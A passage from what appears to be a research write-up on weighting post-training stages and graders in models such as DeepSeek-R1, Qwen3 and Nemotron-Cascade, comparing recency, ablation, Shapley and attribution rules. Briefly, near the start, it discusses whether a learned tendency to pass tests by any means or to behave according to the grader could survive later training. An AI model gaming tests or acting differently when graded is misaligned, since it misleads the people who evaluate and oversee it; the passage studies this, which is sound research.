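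An early stage can also determine what a model learns from a later one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Counting only the last stage would miss this difference. A weighted sum of stages would also miss part of the effect, because the documents changed what the models learned from fine-tuning.

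### The order used in R1 and Qwen3

None of these experiments followed the training order of DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, but the two recipes may differ in which earlier dispositions they remove, because their later graders covered different tasks. R1's reward models scored only general prompts, and DeepSeek's list of training prompts has no category for autonomous work with tools. Any tendency R1 had learned to pass tests by any means could therefore have survived in programming tasks, where verifiers still supplied the main reward. Qwen3's general stage included tool use, so its graders had more chance to affect how the model acts as an agent. But a grader that checks only whether a tool call succeeded would do little to change the motives behind it, and the Qwen Team doesn't say which graders scored those tasks. Given the evidence that training effects can carry over widely, R1's safety rewards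 may also have influenced its programming. These considerations favor giving each stage a separate weight for each behavior, but they aren't enough to estimate the weights.

A direct test would take checkpoints from immediately before and after the preference-graded steps, instill opposed beliefs about the grader in each, and compare their behavior on chat and agentic tasks. If bad behavior fell in chat but sensitivity to the grader stayed the same, the later stage would have changed the behavior without removing the disposition. Without the necessary R1 checkpoint, researchers could approximate this test by adding a preference-graded stage to an open model after its verified training. They would first need a model in which the earlier stage had produced a measurable tendency to follow the grader.

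## Rules for weighting stages, compared on the same pipeline

Combining several stages into one figure requires a rule for how much early training counts compared with late training. The literature does not appear to have a standard one. *DeepSeek-R1* and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describe their stages separately and never combine them. The nearest published method is probably in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much each stage changed a model but does not divide a stage among its graders.

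The table below applies five rules to two pipelines. It gives the model-graded share for R1's second reinforcement learning stage, based on the estimate that reward models scored 11% of the rollouts. One column treats the stage as one unit, and the next divides it at step 1,300, when DeepSeek introduced the reward models. For Nemotron-Cascade, the table gives the weight of the preference stage, which was the first of five stages and used only a reward model.

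| Rule | Weight | R1, one stage | R1, divided at step 1,300 | Nemotron-Cascade, preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | n(k) / Σ n(j) | 11% | 11% | 21% |
| Equal for each stage | 1 / K | 11% | 23% | 20% |
| Last stage only | 1 for the last stage, 0 for the others | 11% | 45% | 0% |
| Exponential recency, 400-step half-life | 2^(−t / half-life) for each step | 24% | 24% | 0.4% |
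| Measured effect | \|e(k)\| / Σ \|e(j)\| | Not measured | Not measured | Depends on the test |

Here n(k) is the number of training steps in stage k, K is the number of stages, t is the number of steps between a given step and the end of training, and e(k) is the measured effect of stage k. The recency weights also need dividing by their sum.

### Amount of training, equal weights and the last stage

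Weighting by amount has no adjustable setting and gives the same result wherever the stage boundaries fall. It matches the idealized theory in which developers regularly update the reference policy and a stage's influence is proportional to its length. However, it treats equal amounts of training as equally effective. It counts a step in full even if the step used a tenth of the usual learning rate or later training erased its effect.

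Equal weights are useful when counts are missing. Readers outside the Qwen Team can't weight Qwen3's two reinforcement learning stages by size, but they can give each stage half the weight. Equal weights also avoid discounting a short stage that may have done everything its developers wanted. NVIDIA's second Nemotron-Cascade recipe used about 30 steps of preference training where the first had used 800, and weighting by steps would give those 30 very little weight. But with equal weights, the result depends on how developers divide training into stages. If DeepSeek had called the last 400 steps of R1's training a separate stage, the model-graded share would have risen from 11% to 23% with no change to the training.

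Counting only the last stage is even more sensitive to where stage boundaries are drawn, since the same relabeling raises R1's share to 45%. The rule is appealing because it needs data from only one stage and describes the training closest to the released model. The training method partly determines whether the rule is a fair approximation, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in experiments with political opinions (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*).

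Liu and colleagues used survey questions that Democrats and Republicans most often answer differently. They applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B on eleven mixtures of those answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic, to produce eleven versions with different leanings. They then trained each version further on each of the eleven mixtures. When the last stage was another round of supervised fine-tuning, a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic was enough to balance any version. When the last stage was DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. When the sequence included GRPO, some versions stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture.

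The last-stage rule would therefore have worked fairly well for supervised fine-tuning and badly for DPO and GRPO. This is evidence against using it for R1 or Qwen3, whose training ended with reinforcement learning, although choosing between survey answers is much simpler than most of what those models learned.

### Exponential recency in R1

Exponential recency weighting falls between counting every step equally and counting only the end of training. A step's weight halves for each half-life of training that follows it. This form would be correct if each later step removed a constant fraction of the earlier step's remaining effect, as in the quadratic model of forgetting along a single direction.

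Let q be the fraction of rollouts that reward models scored during the last 400 steps of R1's second stage. If q stayed constant, the weighted share is:

q × [1 − 2^(−400 / half-life)] / [1 − 2^(−1,700 / half-life)]

With a half-life of 400 steps, the last 400 steps span one half-life and the whole stage spans 4.25. The numerator in brackets is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 1 − 0.053 = 0.947, so the last 400 steps have 52.8% of the weight. Multiplying by the estimated q of 0.452 gives a share of 24%. With a half-life of 100 steps, the last 400 steps have 93.75% of the weight and the share is 42%.

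| Half-life in steps | Weight of the last 400 steps | Model-graded share |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 23.5% | 11% |
| 6,931 | 25% | 11% |
| 693 | 40% | 18% |
| 400 | 53% | 24% |
| 100 | 94% | 42% |
| 69 | 98% | 44% |
| Only the last step counts | 100% | 45% |

Nothing in *DeepSeek-R1* determines the half-life. The figures of 69, 693 and 6,931 steps come from the three illustrative forgetting rates in the quadratic model, and they cover almost the whole possible range. DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, but this does not support a 400-step half-life, because in the standard theory updating the reference policy preserves the effect of earlier training rather than halving it.

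One advantage of a short half-life is that the unknown length of R1's first reinforcement learning stage hardly matters. Adding the rough estimate of 2,500 earlier steps lowers the unweighted share from 11% to 4%, but the share with a 400-step half-life only from 24% to 23%. This stability comes only from assuming that almost nothing from the first stage remained. A short half-life also makes the result depend almost entirely on q, which DeepSeek did not publish either.

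A half-life measured in steps does not transfer easily to another pipeline, because the number of rollouts per step can differ. In R1, 400 steps contained 204,800 rollouts. Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage generated that many in about 200 steps, so a half-life fixed in rollouts would last about half as many steps there.

Even a half-life measured on the right model could mislead, because different effects fade at different rates. Suppose half of each step's effect has a half-life of 69 steps and the rest has a half-life of 6,931. After 400 steps, about 49% of a step's effect is left. Someone who measured retention at that point would infer a half-life of about 390 steps and calculate a model-graded share of 24% for R1. Weighting each step by the effect that survived gives 13%, because the lasting effects come from the whole stage and the fast-fading ones contribute little to the total.

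### Recency and Nemotron-Cascade's reversed order

Nemotron-Cascade is a useful test of half-life weighting because its preference training came first, with 800 steps followed by about 3,000 steps of later training. A 400-step half-life gives the preference stage 0.4% of the total weight, and a 100-step half-life gives it about one part in a billion. Yet Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model kept 89% of that stage's gain on ArenaHard.

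That retention corresponds to a half-life of about 18,000 steps. If the same half-life applied to R1, the model-graded share would be 10.9%, compared with 10.6% when every step counts equally. The two models differ in size, data and training, so there is no strong reason to apply this half-life to R1, but it shows how far a plausible choice such as 400 steps can be from a measured value.

Other skills would need very different half-lives. In *ACLArena*, Wang and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in sequence. The model's mathematics score fell below its original level after two further stages, then partly recovered. No exponential curve can fit this, because an effect that decays exponentially never recovers. A half-life would at least have to be specific to each skill, and a developer who has measured retention for each skill can report those measurements directly.

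### Changes in outputs, weights and scores

Weighting by measured effect avoids assumptions about how training fades, but requires a choice of what to measure. One option is drift in output probabilities. A developer chooses a fixed set of prompts and calculates the average KL divergence between the checkpoints before and after each stage:

e(k) = average over prompts of KL(p(k), p(k − 1))

The developer estimates this by sampling responses from the later checkpoint and subtracting each response's log probability under the earlier checkpoint from its log probability under the later one. This requires saved checkpoints but no further training.

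Drift measures how far each stage moved the model, even if a later stage moved it back. Suppose a model starts by refusing a certain request 10% of the time, one stage raises this to 50%, and the next returns it to 10%. The divergences are 0.51 and 0.37, so the stages get 58% and 42% of the weight, even though together they left the refusal rate unchanged. The weights also depend on the prompts used to measure drift. For example, late safety training that affected only chat would get weight on chat prompts but none on others.

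Averaging over tokens can also hide important changes. Most of the changes Wang and colleagues found between *ACLArena* checkpoints were at a few uncertain positions, which would have little weight in an average.

Parameter displacement is cheaper still, because it needs no prompts:

e(k) = ‖θ(k) − θ(k − 1)‖ / ‖θ(k − 1)‖

Here θ(k) is the vector of all the model's weights after stage k, and the bars denote a vector's length. In *ACLArena*, supervised training typically moved the weights three to seven times as far as reinforcement learning did. In a pipeline with one stage of each kind, this measure would then give supervised training 75% to 88% of the total stage weighting. But the final instruction stage in *ACLArena* used only reinforcement learning and raised the IFEval score by 43.5 points, so distance in weight space is a poor measure of how much behavior changed.

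The direction of the displacement is more informative. Wang and colleagues trained both the base model and the final sequential model on the same mixture of supervised examples, then compared the two weight changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.77, compared with 0.05 for supervised training on unrelated tasks. The weight change from this supervised training therefore depended mainly on the data, so it might be possible to estimate it without rerunning the whole pipeline. Changes from reinforcement learning seemed to depend more on the model's starting point.

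A third measure is the change in published benchmark scores during each stage. These changes add up to the total gain, but the weights vary greatly from test to test. Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage accounted for 112% of the pipeline's net gain on ArenaHard, 73% on LiveCodeBench, and −107% on IFEval. A share above 100% means later stages lost some of the gain, and a negative share means the stage lowered a score that rose overall. Taking absolute values keeps every weight between 0 and 1 but hides whether a stage raised or lowered the score, so the preference stage gets 32% of the weight on IFEval even though it lowered the score.

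A score can also miss an effect that is still present. Liu and colleagues compared models that all favored Republican answers at the end of training but had different leanings after the first stage. They tried to change the models' answers in five ways, some by intervening while the model was running and others by changing its weights. All five had less effect on models that had leaned Republican after the first stage than on models that had been neutral. In two-stage training, for example, an intervention called "override" changed 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second. The first group may have ended training with a stronger leaning, since each category covers a range of scores, and this could explain some of the difference. Still, the first stage may have made the preference harder to change in a way that an ordinary test would not detect.

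### Removing a stage and averaging over orders

A more direct way to measure a stage's effect is to train the model without it. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a stage as the final model's performance minus the performance of a model that skipped that stage but went through all the others. In practice, the next stage starts from the checkpoint that the skipped stage would have started from.

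The credit a stage gets under this definition differs from the change in score during training. In an invented example, a model scores 50 with neither stage A nor stage B, 70 with A alone, 60 with B alone, and 75 with both. Removing A from the full pipeline lowers the score to 60, so A gets 15 points. Removing B lowers it to 70, so B gets 5.

| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
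| Score change during training, A first | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Score change during training, B first | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Removing one stage | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Averaging over both orders | 17.5 | 7.5 | 25 |

The removal credits add up to 20, although the two stages together raised the score by 25. Either stage could have supplied the missing 5 points, so removing only one doesn't reveal them. When one stage depends on another, the credits can instead add up to more than the total, because removing either stage loses much of the same improvement. In *ACLArena*, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for search worked poorly without earlier supervised training, because the model produced valid tool calls less often and ran out of space more often.

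Averaging over orders avoids both problems. A is worth 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, which averages to 17.5. B is worth 10 or 5, which averages to 7.5. This is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. For n stages, the credit for stage i is:

Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other stages, where |S| is the number of stages in S and v(S) is the score after training on only those stages. The credits always add up to the total gain. If verifiers scored all of A and model-based graders scored 60% of B, the model-graded share would be 15% using the removal credits and 18% using the averages. Both figures assume that every rollout in a stage contributed equally to that stage's effect.

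The method is expensive. Five stages require 31 trained models, one for each possible combination. The original run supplies five of these as its own checkpoints, which leaves 26 to train. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, show how to avoid most of this work when all the stages learn from preference pairs. In the ideal case, with the reference policy updated after each source of data, every source adds a fixed amount to the log probability of a response. The result for any combination of sources is then:

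ln p0(x) + Σ [ln p(i, x) − ln p0(x)], summed over the sources in the combination

Here p0(x) is the base model's probability for response x, and p(i, x) is the probability after training on source i alone. The result is correct up to a constant for each prompt. With nine sources, a developer needs nine trained models instead of 511.

Tamine and colleagues tested this on four small models, using a close relative of DPO. Changing the order of the sources altered the models' preferences between responses at most twice as much as rerunning the same order with a different random seed. The formula's predictions were within the same limit. The value of a source also depended somewhat on the reward model used to evaluate it, so this method still gives a separate set of weights for each test.

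All nine sources held the same type of data, and every stage used the same algorithm. A reasoning stage followed by a general stage may behave less simply. Liu and colleagues got different results when they swapped the order of DPO and GRPO. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that order also matters for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiers and on-policy distillation. In one case, reinforcement learning with verifiers produced a much stronger student but made later distillation harmful. In another, two checkpoints with the same accuracy responded very differently to later reinforcement learning. The paper explains that each stage changes the model outputs that the next stage learns from.

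For a real pipeline, the definition of v(S) should therefore keep the remaining stages in their original order. It should also specify whether the developer generates new data when a stage is removed. If R1's first reinforcement learning stage were removed but DeepSeek reused the 600,000 examples it had already generated, the stage would have no measured effect, because the next stage restarted from the base model.

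Late stages take much less compute to remove. The checkpoint before the last stage already exists, so measuring that stage's effect takes two evaluations and no training. DeepSeek could compare R1 with its checkpoint at step 1,300, but this would measure the combined effect of the last 400 steps, including the verifier-graded rollouts. To isolate the reward models' effect, DeepSeek would also have to rerun those 400 steps with only reasoning prompts.

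### Tracing an effect through later training

Data attribution tries to predict, without retraining, what would happen if some training data were removed. The older approach, influence functions, assumes that the final model is optimal for all its training data, so it is unsuitable for a sequence of stages, where the model may have forgotten part of what it learned in the first stage. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead slightly reduce the weight of an example and calculate how that change passes through each later training update.

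An exact calculation would require saving the model at every step. Their method, Source, divides training into segments and uses the average gradient and curvature in each, for which six checkpoints were enough in their experiments. During a segment of n steps with learning rate a, the fraction of an earlier change that survives along a direction with curvature h is approximately:

exp(−a × n × h)

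This is nearly the same as retention in the quadratic model. Source calculates it separately for many directions, so it doesn't need a single half-life for the whole model.

Bae and colleagues tested two-stage training on images. In one experiment, the first stage used digits rotated by four angles and the second used a fifth angle. They predicted how removing random halves of the first-stage data would change the final model, then retrained it to check. Source predicted the results better than influence functions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends following the training path when a model has not converged, which is usual at the end of a reinforcement learning stage.

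Zhang and colleagues extend this approach to whole stages and include momentum and weight decay, two features of practical optimizers that affect how long a change lasts. They add up the estimated effects of all the steps in a stage, then compare the total with the result of retraining without that stage. For a Gemma model fine-tuned in three stages to detect toxic comments, the correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. For a smaller image model trained on photographs of faces, they were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84.

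High correlations are encouraging, but they don't measure the size of effects, which stage weights depend on. If every estimate for one stage were half its true size, the correlation would still be perfect, but the stage would get too little weight. The error can also be larger for early stages. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that contains the factor exp(2 × a × Λ × m), where a is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and m is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. If 2 × a × Λ were 0.001, this factor would be 1.5 for a stage that began 400 steps before the end of training and 45 for one that began 3,800 steps before, as Nemotron-Cascade's preference stage did.

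Stages with several graders are also difficult to measure. When Zhang and colleagues added poisoned examples to an image dataset, their method identified the affected batches less well if the examples were spread evenly across all batches. In the last 400 steps of R1, reward models and verifiers probably scored rollouts in the same batches, so an estimate for each batch could not separate the two kinds of grader well. Attribution for individual rollouts, as in Source, would be more suitable.

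The largest model in the experiments by Bae and colleagues had 120 million parameters, and no published test comes close to R1's 671 billion. Both methods also follow a fixed sequence of training data, whereas in reinforcement learning a change to an early stage would change the later rollouts. Both methods would need further development before anyone could use them to weight graders in a large reasoning model.

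### Reporting each stage separately

A single figure is convenient for comparing models or setting a threshold, but readers can't recover the underlying counts from it. A model-graded share of 24% could mean that reward models scored 24% of all rollouts, or that they scored 11% and the developer applied a 400-step half-life. With a table of the stages, readers can apply whichever rule suits their question. The table below lists the reinforcement learning stages of R1 and Qwen3. Qwen3's step count is from its 235-billion-parameter model, and its scores are from its 32-billion-parameter model.

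| Item | R1, first stage | R1, second stage | Qwen3, reasoning stage | Qwen3, general stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Undisclosed | 1,700 | 170 | Undisclosed |
| Rollouts per step | 512 | Probably 512 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Grader types | Verifiers | Verifiers; two reward models in the last 400 steps | Mainly verifiers | Verifiers, a judge with reference answers, and a reward model |
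| Model-graded share of rollouts | 0% | Undisclosed; estimated at 11% | Undisclosed; probably near 0% | Undisclosed |
| Starting checkpoint | Base model after supervised training on cold-start examples | Base model after supervised training on about 800,000 examples | Base model after supervised training on worked reasoning | Reasoning checkpoint after further supervised training |
| Reference policy | Replaced every 400 steps | Probably the same | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
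| AIME 2024, before and after | 59.0 to 74.0 | 78.1 to 79.8 | Undisclosed to 83.8 | 81.9 to 81.4 |
| ArenaHard, before and after | 77.0 to 73.2 | 75.6 to 92.3 | Undisclosed to 86.8 | 89.4 to 93.8 |
| Retention at the end of training | Does not apply, because DeepSeek restarted from the base model | No later stage | Unknown without the earlier scores; AIME ended at 81.4 | No later stage |

The starting checkpoint is essential for judging whether it makes sense to add up the steps. Adding them is easier to justify for Qwen3 than for R1. The reference policy shows whether the drift penalty pulled the model back toward an earlier version. Retention should always be reported with the name of the test, and ideally with the scores behind it. If a model is distilled from several specialists, each specialist needs its own set of columns, along with the fraction of the student's training that it supervised.

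The developers could easily fill most of the gaps. For R1, the most useful additions would be the mix of prompts in the last 400 steps and the scores at step 1,300. For Qwen3, they would be the length of the general stage and the number of rollouts each grader scored.

If a single figure is still needed, weighting by rollouts is probably the best default because it has no adjustable setting and does not depend on stage boundaries. A developer who prefers a recency weight should also publish the unweighted share, the half-life, and the retention measurements that support the weighting. For R1, that would mean reporting an estimated 11% for the second stage, since no published measurement supports raising it to 24% or 42%.
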